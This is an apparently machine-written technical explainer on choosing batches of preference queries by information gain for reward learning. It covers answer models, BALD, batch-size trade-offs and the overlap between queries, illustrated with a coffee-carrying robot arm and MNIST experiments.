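# Choosing batches of preference queries and queries with several options by information gain

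## Preference queries and how their information is measured

Preference learning is a family of methods for inferring what a person values from their choices. The person picks the best of two or more options, and a program adjusts a numerical model of the person's values to fit the answer. This approach is useful when people can judge options more easily than they can specify what they want. As Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) point out in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, hardly anyone can give a robot arm's movement a numerical score, and even experts find it difficult to guide an arm with many joints through a good example. Choosing between two recorded movements is much easier. Chatbot developers use the same kind of data in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, to people's choices between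 pairs of answers, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well.

The weakness of preference queries is that each choice reveals little. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh, 2021), which describes a software library for the field, gives the example of two cars at an intersection, one speeding up and one slowing down. A person's choice between them yields at most one bit of information. Answering takes people's time, so it helps to select questions by how much their answers will probably reveal. The usual measure of this is information gain.

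### A robot arm with a cup of coffee

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) simulate a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee across a workspace with a laptop on it and a person nearby. A preference query shows someone two or more trajectories, which are recorded or simulated movements of the arm, and asks which is best. A query with two options is called a comparison.

A few numbers, the features, summarise each trajectory. Three are enough here: how far the cup stays from the laptop, how far it stays from the person, and how upright it remains. Write Φ(x) for the list of features of trajectory x. The linear reward model then says that the person's liking for x is a weighted sum,

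R(x) = θ·Φ(x),

where θ, the reward parameters, holds one weight per feature. The features are known and the weights are not. Learning what the person wants means learning θ.

A comparison between trajectories A and B depends only on the difference in their rewards. Under a linear reward, that difference is θ·ψ, where ψ = Φ(A) − Φ(B). Biyik and colleagues note that this feature-difference vector ψ contains everything a comparison can reveal about θ. Two pairs of trajectories with the same ψ are therefore equivalent queries, even if they look nothing alike on screen.

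For chatbots, an option is a response to a prompt, and its features are numbers that a language model computes from the text. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) keeps the reward linear in such features. Many other reward models are neural networks. In those, θ stands for the network's weights and there is no fixed ψ, but the difference between two rewards still determines the probability of each answer to the query.

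The candidate queries form the pool. For the robot, the pool can be every pair from a bank of trajectories, so 1,000 trajectories give 499,500 pairs. In the chatbot setting of *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024), each entry in the pool is a prompt with two answers already attached.

The system represents what it has learned about θ as a probability distribution, called the belief. The belief rarely has a simple formula, so programs store a collection of samples from it instead. Biyik and colleagues draw theirs with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the possible weights that spends more time where the belief puts more probability. Each posterior sample is one complete guess at the person's weights, and the system is still uncertain where the samples disagree. Sampling this way takes a great deal of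 computation for a large neural network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for language reward models, calls ensembles the predominant approach for those models. In an ensemble, developers train several reward models separately and treat each one roughly as a sample. Melo and colleagues save computation by training only small networks on top of one frozen language model. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, confine the belief to a small subspace of the network's weights, so they can draw as many samples as they like.

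### From rewards to answer probabilities

People do not always pick the option with the higher reward. Melo and colleagues put the typical agreement between labellers of language-model answers at 60% to 75%. A learner therefore needs a model of how people answer, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. The probability that the person picks A over B is

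P(A | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β θ·ψ)).

When the two rewards are equal, θ·ψ is zero and the probability is one half. As A's advantage grows, the probability approaches 1. The constant β sets how consistent the person's answers are. Papers often call it a temperature, which is confusing because a larger β makes the answers less random. Many omit β and let the size of θ set the consistency instead.

With K options and a single pick, which makes a choice query, the model generalises to the softmax formula:

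P(k | θ) = exp(β R(x_k)) / [exp(β R(x_1)) + … + exp(β R(x_K))].

Suppose β is 1 and three trajectories have rewards 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives choice probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With two options (K = 2), the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

After an answer q arrives, Bayes' rule updates the belief by setting the new probability of each θ proportional to its old probability times P(q | θ). This raises the probability of guesses at the weights that made the answer likely and lowers the probability of the rest.

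These calculations, and every score built on them, depend on the answer model. If people are much less consistent on some kinds of pairs than β implies, the calculations overstate how informative their answers are. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) list this as a limitation of their method in *Asking Easy Questions*, but they also show how to learn β along with θ.

### Entropy and mutual information

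Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity whose possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

and with base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a certain outcome has none. A coin that lands heads 95% of the time has 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322 = 0.286 bits. One can nearly predict it, so there is little left to find out by tossing it.

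The information gain of a query is the amount by which its answer should reduce the entropy of the belief. The answer is not yet in, so the calculation averages over the possible answers, weighted by how likely the current belief makes them:

I(θ; q) = H(θ) − average over q of H(θ | q).

A query's expected information gain is the mutual information between its answer and θ. A particular answer can leave the belief about θ more spread out than before if it contradicts what the system already believed likely, but the spread never increases on average over the possible answers.

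As a recipe the formula is awkward. It asks for the entropy of the belief after every possible answer to every query in the pool. With 500,000 comparisons, the number that Bıyık and colleagues search over in their simulations, that would mean a million hypothetical updates before a single question goes out. The way round this is a short piece of algebra. The gain is the average of log₂ [P(θ | q) / P(θ)], and by Bayes' rule that ratio equals P(q | θ) / P(q). Substituting it and splitting the logarithm gives

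I(θ; q) = H(q) − average over θ of H(q | θ).

Both entropies now concern the answer, which for a comparison has only two possible values. H(q) is the entropy of the predicted answer, computed by averaging P(q | θ) over the belief and then taking the entropy. The formula subtracts the entropy that the answer would still have if θ were known, averaged over θ. This subtracted term measures noise, which is the person's own inconsistency.

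Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, gave this score its usual name, BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. The idea of choosing experiments by expected information is much older (they trace it to Lindley in 1956), but they reduced the computation needed for flexible models by working with the entropy of the answer. Preference learning was one of their two applications. They treated each pair of items as a single input to a yes-or-no classifier, with the answer depending only on the difference between the two items' hidden values. They used the cumulative normal distribution where Bradley-Terry uses the logistic, which makes little difference in practice.

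A few lines of code can estimate a query's information gain from M posterior samples. The code first computes the probability of each answer under every sample. The estimate is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average of the entropies under each sample. Bıyık and colleagues show that this estimate approaches the true gain as M grows.

### One comparison worked through

Suppose the belief about the coffee carrier gives probability one half to each of two possibilities. Under θ₁ = (1, 0, 0) the person cares only about the laptop, and under θ₂ = (0, 1, 0) only about the cup's distance from people. Let β be 2.94. Trajectory A stays one unit farther from the laptop than B, and B stays one unit farther from the person than A, so ψ = (1, −1, 0). The probability of the answer "A" is 0.95 under θ₁ and 0.05 under θ₂.

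Averaged over the belief, "A" has probability one half, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If θ were known, the two answers would have probabilities of 95% and 5% in either case, with an entropy of 0.286 bits. The information gain is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits. The entropy of the belief about θ falls by the same amount, because the belief is an even split with 1 bit of entropy before the question and a 95-to-5 split with 0.286 bits after either answer.

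Suppose two trajectories differ only in how upright the cup stays. Neither θ₁ nor θ₂ gives that feature any weight, so the probability of answering "A" is 50% under both. The predicted answer again has an entropy of 1 bit, but all of it is noise, so the information gain is zero. The table adds three queries under the same belief, with rounded values.

| How A and B differ | ψ | P(A) under θ₁ | P(A) under θ₂ | Entropy of predicted answer | Average entropy once θ is known | Gain in bits |
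|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A farther from laptop, B farther from person | (1, −1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.000 | 0.286 | 0.714 |
| A farther from laptop only | (1, 0, 0) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.849 | 0.643 | 0.205 |
| Same trade-off as the top row, much smaller | (0.29, −0.29, 0) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| A more upright only | (0, 0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| A farther from both | (1, 1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 |

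Three of these queries have two equally likely predicted answers, but their information gains range from 0 to 0.714 bits. A rule that selects queries only by how unpredictable their answers are would rank all three equally.

### Why the noise term matters

Bıyık and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has to learn how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. Trying to halve the range efficiently leads to a choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, which nobody can tell apart. Subtracting the noise in the person's answers favours pairs where the system cannot predict the answer but the person can choose confidently.

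Their experiments are a fair test of that subtraction, perhaps fairer than the paper makes explicit. The rival method, volume removal, scores a comparison as 2p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "A". This ranks comparisons exactly as the entropy of the predicted answer would, so the two methods differ only in the noise term. Volume removal gives its top score even to a query that shows the same trajectory twice. Across four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn sets of weights, learning was faster with information gain, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers. The researchers then asked real people 15 questions from each method, with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a physical robot. Participants rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks and preferred the resulting behaviour in the two simulated ones. The groups were small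 and the tasks had only a handful of features, but the results are in the direction the formula predicts.

Subtracting the noise term can change the ranking of queries only if the noise varies from query to query. Houlsby and colleagues found that selecting by predicted-answer entropy alone did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points, but matched BALD on many of their real datasets, which they took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise. With preferences the noise always varies, because under Bradley-Terry a pair with nearly equal rewards is noisier than one with very different rewards.

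This seems to clash with *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the informative pairs. The two views are closer than they look. The best query in the table is itself a tie under the average of θ₁ and θ₂, and it is informative because it is lopsided under each of them. And once the belief has narrowed so far that all plausible θ give about the same answer probability p, the gain is approximately

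p(1 − p) β² Var(θ·ψ) / (2 ln 2),

where Var(θ·ψ) is the variance of the reward difference under the belief. The factor p(1 − p) peaks at a tie. So late in learning near-ties do become attractive, provided that the options still differ in some way the system is unsure about. Two trajectories that are alike in every feature are a tie with zero variance, and asking about them is useless at any stage.

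Measuring information in bits also helps the system decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's gain, for instance for the person's time, and prove that the system should stop once even the best remaining query has a negative net gain. Deciding how many bits to subtract for a minute of someone's attention is presumably the hard part in practice. Information gain also rewards learning θ itself, including weights that may never affect what the robot does. For someone who only wants the best trajectory, the APReL library of Bıyık and colleagues includes alternatives that are based on the loss from acting on a wrong guess.

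### Several queries at once, or more options in one

So far the system asks one comparison, updates the belief and scores the pool again. It can instead choose a batch of b queries before any of their answers arrive, so that several people can answer in parallel or one person need not wait between questions. The system then maximises the joint information gain, which is the mutual information between θ and all b answers taken together. This is generally less than the sum of the separate gains. A single query can also show K options, where K is three or more. If the person picks only the best, the softmax formula already gives the answer probabilities and the gain formula applies unchanged. If the person puts the options in order, the query is a ranking query, and the system needs a probability for every possible order. The Plackett-Luce model supplies these probabilities by applying the softmax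 repeatedly. The values of b and K can be chosen independently, so a system can send out a batch of ten queries with four options each.

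## When to ask in batches and when to ask one at a time

When the program asks questions in a batch, it can't use the answer to one to choose the next. But batching saves time, because with batches of ten the program refits its belief and rescores the pool only once every ten answers. Biyik and colleagues point out that this matters most for reward models that are slow to refit. Participants in an earlier robot study complained about how slowly the questions came. Several people can share a batch only if they want roughly the same thing, since all their answers update a single θ.

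### The loss in an exact case

In the coffee-carrying robot example, suppose the only unknown is w, how much the person values distance from the laptop relative to distance from people, and that w is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8. Trajectory A keeps the cup one unit farther from the laptop than B does, and B keeps it c units farther from the person than A does. Someone who never makes mistakes prefers A exactly when w is greater than c. The system therefore learns from each comparison whether w is above the cutoff c, which it sets by choosing the trajectories.

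If the system asks one question at a time, it starts with a cutoff of 4.5, which leaves four values. The next cutoff is 2.5 or 6.5, depending on the answer, and leaves two values. A third question identifies the value. Eight equally likely values have an entropy of 3 bits, so the three answers remove all of the entropy.

If the system has to fix all three cutoffs in advance, its best choice is 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5. Only four of the eight combinations of yes-or-no answers can occur, because a weight above 6.5 is also above 4.5 and 2.5. The answers sort the eight values into four pairs, which gives 2 bits. In general, b cutoffs make b + 1 intervals, so a batch of b questions gives at most log₂(b + 1) bits. Separating all eight values in one batch takes seven questions.

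There are many options between these extremes. For example, four questions in two rounds are enough to identify one of the eight values. The first round asks about three cutoffs that divide the values into pairs, and the second asks about one cutoff within the remaining pair. The options for 1,024 possible values are as follows.

| Questions per round | Rounds | Questions in all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
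| 3 | 5 | 15 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 1,023 | 1 | 1,023 |

A single unknown trade-off is a hard case for batches. Suppose instead that θ has three independent weights, each either high or low, and that the system can test each weight with one comparison. The three comparisons give 3 bits whether the system asks them one at a time, in any order, or all at once, because waiting for an answer helps only if the answer changes which question is best next.

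Wrong answers also reduce the loss from asking in batches. The next table uses the same eight values as before, but now every answer has a fixed probability of being wrong. Under a Bradley-Terry model, more of the mistakes would fall near the cutoff. When asking one at a time, we choose the question with the highest information gain at each step.

| Wrong answers | Three in turn | Best three together | Share kept by the batch |
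|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 bits | 2.00 bits | 67% |
| 5% | 2.14 bits | 1.51 bits | 71% |
| 30% | 0.35 bits | 0.32 bits | 89% |

When nearly a third of the answers are wrong, the first answer barely changes the belief, so waiting for it before choosing the next query gains little. Two people who each err independently 30% of the time would agree on 58% of pairs. That is only slightly below the 60% to 75% agreement that Melo and colleagues report for labellers of language-model answers, so the loss from batching may be fairly small for such labellers, at least with batches of this size.

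### How much time batches save

Biyik and colleagues timed single questions and batches of ten on five simulated robot tasks. For each single question, their program built a pair of trajectories by optimising the starting state and every control input. For Fetch, a robot arm with seven inputs over 19 time steps, it had to optimise 266 numbers across the two trajectories plus the starting state, and it could not produce questions in a reasonable time. For batches, the program chose from 500,000 ready-made pairs.

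| Task | Seconds per question, singly | Seconds per question, batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Driver (a car in traffic) | 36.4 | 2.9 |
| Tosser (throwing an object at baskets) | 46.2 | 2.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 69.4 | 3.0 |
| Swimmer | 146.3 | 2.9 |
| Fetch | no result | 3.4 |

The batch column gives times for the paper's main method, with the time for a whole batch divided by ten. A whole batch in the Driver task therefore took about 29 seconds, not much less than the 36 seconds for one question built on its own.

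The researchers concede that one could call the timing comparison biased, because the two conditions searched different spaces of queries. They reply that a batch method scores the pool only once for every ten questions, while a single-question method would have to draw new posterior samples after every answer even if it used the same pool. This is fair, but on equal terms the speed-up would be roughly tenfold, the size of the batch, rather than the fiftyfold implied by the Swimmer row of the table. In Driver, the simplest and slowest ways of assembling a batch differed by less than half a second per question, so nearly all of the 29 seconds must have gone on sampling and on scoring the pool, and a single question from that pool would need both.

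The difference in search spaces also makes the learning results harder to interpret. In Lunar Lander and Tosser, the single-question method learned poorly even when measured per question, because its optimiser failed to find good trajectories, so those curves don't measure the benefit of adapting to each answer. In a comparison of learning over the first four minutes of computation, averaged over 100 runs, batches clearly outperformed both single questions and random ones. Simulated users gave the answers, so this comparison favours methods that produce many questions quickly and leaves out the time a real person would need to watch the trajectories.

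A cleaner test varied only the batch size. The researchers ran the Driver task 100 times with randomly drawn weights, and shortlisted 20 candidate queries for every place in the batch. As expected, larger batches took less computation per question but needed more questions to learn the weights. The researchers did not name a best size, and used ten in their other experiments.

Ten people also answered 150 questions in each of two tasks, in batches of ten. About 70 answers were enough for safe and sensible driving, and about 100 for reasonable convergence in the tossing task. This shows that batches work with real people, but nobody in the study answered questions chosen one at a time, so it doesn't measure how much is lost by batching.

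### What theory guarantees

*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) proves a larger version of the cutoff example. With n possible questions, a fixed list can need a number proportional to n, while binary search needs only about log n.

Their main result is that asking whichever question looks best now achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best possible strategy achieves with the same number of questions, if two conditions hold. No question can have a negative expected benefit, and the expected benefit of a given question must never rise as answers come in, a property called adaptive submodularity. Comparisons answered without mistakes have this property if one measures progress by how much probability the answers have ruled out. A guess at θ that an answer eliminates never comes back, so each remaining question has less left to eliminate.

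A related guarantee bounds the number of questions needed to identify θ completely. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) gives the strongest known bound as ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the probability of the least likely value of θ. For the eight values, this is ln 8 + 1, or about 3.1, times the optimum. Binary search reaches the optimum there, so such bounds can be very loose.

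*Near-optimal Batch Mode Active Learning and Adaptive Submodular Optimization* (Chen and Krause, 2013) extends the idea to batches. Under the same property, a greedy strategy is competitive with the best possible batch strategy and, in some cases, even with asking one question at a time. Batches of a fixed size avoid the poor result of the single large batch in the cutoff example because they still adapt between rounds. In that example, batches of b questions require about b / log₂(b + 1) times as many questions as asking one at a time, or 2.9 times as many for batches of ten, however many values the weight can take.

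Information gain with noisy answers does not have this property, because an answer can raise the gain of the next question. Suppose the belief gives θ₁ a probability of 90% and θ₂ 10%, and a comparison identifies the right one 90% of the time. Its information gain is 0.21 bits. If the person gives the less likely answer, θ₂, the belief becomes an even split, and a second comparison of the same kind has a gain of 0.53 bits, more than twice that of the first.

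Averaged over both possible first answers, the gain of the second comparison does fall, to 0.12 bits. Only this average matters within a batch, because no answers arrive while the system is choosing. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) proves that information gain has ordinary diminishing returns when the answers are independent of one another given θ, so there is still a guarantee for adding queries to a batch one by one. The proof doesn't apply from one round to the next, because the system then reacts to particular answers.

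*Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021), which fits a mixture of several people's rewards, notes that choosing each query by information gain can be much worse than a constant factor from the optimum in pathological settings. Golovin and colleagues construct a case in which this method needs on the order of n / log n times as many tests as the best strategy, where n is the number of hypotheses. It does badly there because some tests reveal little separately but a great deal together. The goal in their case is only to find which group of hypotheses contains the truth, so the nearest equivalent for preferences is probably a system that needs to learn one coarse fact, such as which of two robot behaviours to use, rather than θ itself.

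*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) proves that greedy selection is nearly optimal under noise if different outcomes remain sufficiently separable. When the separation is too small, greedy selection can miss the informative tests. Preference queries are not generally guaranteed to have enough separation, because answers are so noisy when options are nearly tied.

None of this is a strong reason to avoid information gain, because a guarantee about a score is useful only if the score itself is. Volume removal, the alternative score from the previous section, does satisfy adaptive submodularity, yet it learned more slowly than random questions in the Lunar Lander experiment of *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*. Information gain reached the same predictive accuracy with about 35% less data than random selection and about 60% less than volume removal.

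### Choosing the batch size

Since theory does not supply a value for b, the choice comes down mostly to time. Let T be the time to refit the belief and choose new questions, a the time a person takes to answer one, and m the number of people answering. A round of b questions then lasts about T + ab/m. A reasonable starting point is

b = mT/a,

rounded to a whole number, with m as the minimum so that nobody sits idle. At this size people spend as long answering as they spend waiting, and answers come in at half the fastest possible rate. Doubling b raises that to two thirds, but each question is then less well informed by earlier answers. If one person is answering and refitting takes less time than an answer, the rule gives b = 1 and there is little reason to batch at all.

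Some problems call for a different batch size b than the rule gives. Larger batches make sense when many separate weights are unknown or when answers are very noisy. If each answer comes from an expensive specialist, b should be smaller, because the number of questions is more limited than the time.

The best batch size may also change during learning. Biyik and colleagues suggest starting with small batches and making them larger, because the first questions are the most informative, but they leave this to future research. In the cutoff example without mistakes, the order makes no difference, since one question followed by a batch of two gives 2.5 bits and so does a batch of two followed by one question. The suggestion looks better when answers are noisy. Golovin and Krause describe temperature sensors whose readings follow a joint normal distribution. The remaining uncertainty depends only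 on which sensors have reported, not on what they measured, so waiting for a reading before choosing the next sensor gains nothing. A belief about θ usually comes to resemble a normal distribution after many comparisons, and one more answer then hardly changes which questions are best.

Suppose refitting and scoring take 30 seconds, about as long as a batch took in the Driver task, and one person answers each question in 10 seconds. The rule then gives a batch size of b = 3. The table compares three batch sizes under two noiseless extremes, one where every question concerns the same trade-off and one where each concerns a different weight and gives a full bit of information.

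| b | Length of round | Bits per minute, one trade-off | Bits per minute, separate weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 s | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 60 s | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 130 s | 1.6 | 4.6 |

A batch size of three is best for the single trade-off, while ten or more works better with separate weights. With five people answering in parallel, the rule gives b = 15, and a round still takes one minute.

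## Why the highest-scoring queries overlap

The simplest way to fill a batch of size b is top-scoring selection, which scores every query in the pool separately and takes the b highest. Biyik and colleagues call this method greedy, and it ranked last overall among six methods in their simulated robot tasks.

A query scores high when its answer would settle something the system is unsure about. Any other query that would settle the same thing also scores high, so near-copies of one question fill the top of the ranking. In the coffee robot's pool, swapping trajectory A for one that is almost the same barely changes ψ, and therefore the information gain. The same problem arises when queries are built from scratch. Biyik and colleagues warn that small changes to a trajectory hardly affect the score, so an optimiser can return nearly the same query several times.

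The cutoff example from the previous section shows how much information top-scoring selection can lose. With eight equally likely values of w and no mistakes, a cutoff of 4.5 has a gain of 1 bit, and its neighbours, 3.5 and 5.5, have 0.95 bits each. Top-scoring selection picks these three, which together give 1.81 bits, while 2.5, 4.5 and 6.5 give 2 bits. With 1,024 values, the three highest-scoring cutoffs are right next to each other in the middle of the range. Each has a gain of almost exactly 1 bit, but together they give only 1.02 bits, while cutoffs at the quarter points still give 2. A finer pool makes top-scoring selection worse because it contains closer copies of the best question.

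Each score is correct for a query sent on its own. For a mixture of ratings and comparisons, *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) explains that the mistake is to value each evaluation as if it were the only one in the batch. *Stochastic Batch Acquisition* (2021) points out that taking the top-scoring queries assumes that new answers won't reorder the rest. In a test with a handwritten-digit classifier, the rankings before and after adding new data agreed less as the batch grew.

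### An example with two bits

Suppose the system needs to learn two things about the person with the coffee: whether they worry about the laptop, and whether they worry about spills. The four combinations are equally likely, so θ consists of two independent bits. The pool has three comparisons:

- The laptop query has an answer that matches the laptop bit 95% of the time. Its gain is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits.
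- A near-copy of the laptop query uses slightly different trajectories and has the same error rate, so its gain is also 0.714 bits.
- The spill query has an answer that matches the spill bit 90% of the time. Its gain is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

For a batch of two, top-scoring selection takes the laptop query and its near-copy, whose individual gains add up to 1.427 bits. We calculate their joint gain from the entropy of the pair of answers. The answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. The two ways of agreeing therefore have probability 0.4525 each and the two ways of disagreeing 0.0475 each, so the entropy is 1.453 bits. Subtracting 0.286 bits of noise for each answer leaves a joint gain of 0.880 bits.

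| Batch | Sum of separate gains | Joint gain | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop query and near-copy | 1.427 | 0.880 | 0.547 |
| Laptop query and spill query | 1.245 | 1.245 | 0 |

The batch with the lower sum gives about 40% more information.

### Overlap is total correlation

The overlap has a simple formula. Write q₁, …, q_b for the answers and Nᵢ for the noise term of answer i. The sum of the separate gains is

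[H(q₁) − N₁] + … + [H(q_b) − N_b].

The joint gain is the entropy of all the answers together minus their joint noise. If the answers are independent of one another once θ is known, the joint noise is just N₁ + … + N_b, and the joint gain is

H(q₁, …, q_b) − (N₁ + … + N_b).

Subtracting the joint gain from the sum cancels every noise term:

overlap = H(q₁) + … + H(q_b) − H(q₁, …, q_b).

The right-hand side is the total correlation of the predicted answers, a standard measure of how strongly several quantities depend on one another. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) proves the identity with probability densities, and *Speeding Up BatchBALD* (Kirsch, 2023) states it in terms of entropies, as here. In the two-bit example, the answers to the laptop query and its near-copy each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the formula gives 1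 + 1 − 1.453 = 0.547 bits, as in the table.

Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero only when the predicted answers are independent. The joint gain therefore cannot exceed the sum of the separate gains, which Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019) also prove in *BatchBALD*. By this formula, two queries overlap to the extent that, under the current belief, knowing one answer would help predict the other.

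Queries that look quite different can overlap. The earlier belief was split evenly between a person who cares only about the laptop and one who cares only about people. Under that belief, the question about only the laptop distance gives 0.205 bits on its own, but it adds just 0.044 bits to a batch containing the question that trades the two distances against each other, because both help decide between the same two values of θ. Under a wider belief, the same two questions could overlap much less.

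### What a repeated question is worth

The near-copy of the laptop query still adds about 0.17 bits, because asking again averages out some of the error. If both answers agree, the chance that both are wrong is only 0.3%. If they conflict, they cancel, and the system's estimate returns to what it was before either query.

Repeating a question can be the best option. If more than about 26% of answers to the spill query were wrong, its gain would be below 0.17 bits, and the laptop query with its near-copy would be the best pair in the pool. Similarly, Ober, Diethe and colleagues (2025), in *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities*, found that the batch of two with the highest joint gain in a small classification problem was the same point twice. They consider this a flaw in the joint score and argue that noise in the labels reduces the penalty for choosing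 similar points.

A near-copy of an earlier query is worth asking if the two answers are independent once θ is known. But someone who sees the same question twice in ten minutes may remember their first answer and give it again. The near-copy then adds nothing, although the standard calculation still gives it 0.17 bits. When the answers are not independent given θ, the overlap is the total correlation of the predicted answers minus the average total correlation that remains once θ is known. For the person who repeats their answer, this is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits, the near-copy's entire score. It therefore seems sensible to send deliberate repeats to different people, provided that they share roughly the same θ.

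The value of copies also depends on how noisy the answers are. The next table compares the laptop query at two error rates.

| Wrong answers | Gain of one query | Added by one copy | Ten copies, summed | Ten copies, jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.714 | 0.167 | 7.14 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.119 | 0.100 | 1.19 | 0.68 |

At a 5% error rate, the summed gain of ten copies of a query is 7.14 bits, although the quantity they measure has only 1 bit of entropy. At 30%, close to the rate estimated earlier for labellers of language-model answers, a second copy adds 84% as much information as the first, so a single duplicate does little harm. But the actual gain from ten copies is still more than 40% below the sum.

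Overlap also tends to shrink as the system learns. Before any answers, the joint gain of the laptop query and its near-copy is 62% of the sum of their separate gains. After one answer about the laptop, the figure for another such pair would be 73%. Kirsch argues that predictions become independent with unlimited data, and conjectures that top-scoring selection then approximates joint scoring well, though not early on.

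### Repeated MNIST

The best-known demonstration of the problem, by Kirsch and colleagues, uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They included each training image three times, adding random noise so that the copies differed slightly. They first trained a neural network on 20 labelled images, two of each digit, and then added labels in batches of ten. They represented the belief with ten rough posterior samples, made by randomly switching off some of the network's units. The network learned more slowly when each batch contained the top-scoring images than when the images were chosen at random.

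Random selection can beat taking the top scorers because a random batch of ten from such a large pool will rarely contain two copies of the same image. If the three copies of an image were always selected together, a top-scoring batch of ten would cover only four different images.

The researchers then varied the number of copies and recorded how many labels the network needed to reach 90% accuracy. They compared choosing the top-scoring items with a method that scores the batch jointly.

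| Extra copies of each image | Labels needed, top-scoring | Labels needed, joint score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 100 |
| 1 | 160 | 100 |
| 2 | 280 | 100 |
| 4 | 300 | 100 |

All the methods worked with the same images, so the rise in the number of labels that top-scoring selection needed is good evidence that near-copies cause the loss. With five versions of each image, it needed 2.5 times as many labels, a smaller increase than the number of copies alone would suggest. Noise in the scores may be part of the reason. Kirsch and colleagues deliberately left some random variation in the separate scores because it usually helped, and this variation would sometimes give different scores to copies that would otherwise have tied.

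Top-scoring selection also failed to beat random selection on EMNIST, a larger collection of letters and digits, with batches of five and no added copies. Rubashevskii and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with four noisy versions of each image and again found top-scoring selection clearly worse than random when they sampled the belief by switching off units. The same happened on a collection of clothing images without planted copies. The original MNIST test may still exaggerate the problem, because the researchers planted the copies themselves and labels for digits contain so little noise that a second copy is almost useless.

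Preference data can naturally contain many near-duplicates. In the Reddit data that Melo and colleagues used, about 93,000 comparisons of summaries share only about 14,000 prompts. When they chose batches by scoring each comparison's information gain separately, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct, and learning was no faster than with random batches. The same method beat random selection on a smaller set of news articles. Two comparisons with the same prompt can still be different questions, and Melo and colleagues also blame poor uncertainty estimates, so overlap probably explains only part of the Reddit result.

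### Checking a proposed batch

A simple check is to divide the joint gain of a proposed batch by the sum of its separate gains:

r = joint gain / sum of separate gains.

Computing the joint gain takes more computation than computing the separate ones, but for a handful of comparisons the same posterior samples are enough. The ratio r is 1 when the queries don't overlap, and it can't fall below 1/b because a batch always gives at least as much information as its best single query. If the queries have similar scores, b × r is roughly the number of non-overlapping queries that would give the same information. The laptop query and its near-copy have r = 0.62, so together they give as much information as about 1.2 non-overlapping queries. Ten copies with a 5% error rate have r = 0.14, which is equivalent to about 1.4.

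A low ratio means that most queries in the batch cover things that the rest of the batch would already settle. The usual remedy is to replace some of the queries, or to send a smaller batch and update the belief sooner. Some overlap is unavoidable when there is only one thing to learn. Even the most informative batch of three cutoffs for eight values has r = 0.76. *Batch Bayesian Active Learning with Partial Batch Label Sampling* (2025) notes that the dependence between high-scoring items differs between datasets, which is a good reason not to use a fixed pass mark. Comparing the joint gain of the proposed batch with that of several random batches of the same size is more useful. If the random batches do better, choosing the top-scoring queries is doing harm.

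Maximising the ratio is a poor way to choose a batch, because nearly useless queries can have no overlap. If the spill query had an error rate of 30%, pairing it with the laptop query would give r = 1 but only 0.832 bits, less than the 0.880 bits from the laptop query and its near-copy. The choice between batches should depend on the joint gain, and the ratio helps explain why a batch with high separate scores has a low joint gain.

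Kirsch suggests using total correlation to filter queries while building the batch. The system adds the highest-scoring query to the batch, removes every query in the pool whose total correlation with it is above a chosen limit, and repeats until no queries remain. The limit therefore also determines the batch size. Kirsch leaves this idea to future work, so how well it performs is unknown.

Small ensembles can make the ratio misleadingly low. A belief that consists of M equally weighted models has an entropy of at most log₂ M bits, and no batch can have a joint gain above that. For five models the limit is 2.32 bits, so if ten queries have separate gains of 0.5 bits each, the ratio can't exceed 0.46, even if the queries are about ten unrelated things.

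## Scoring a batch by its joint information

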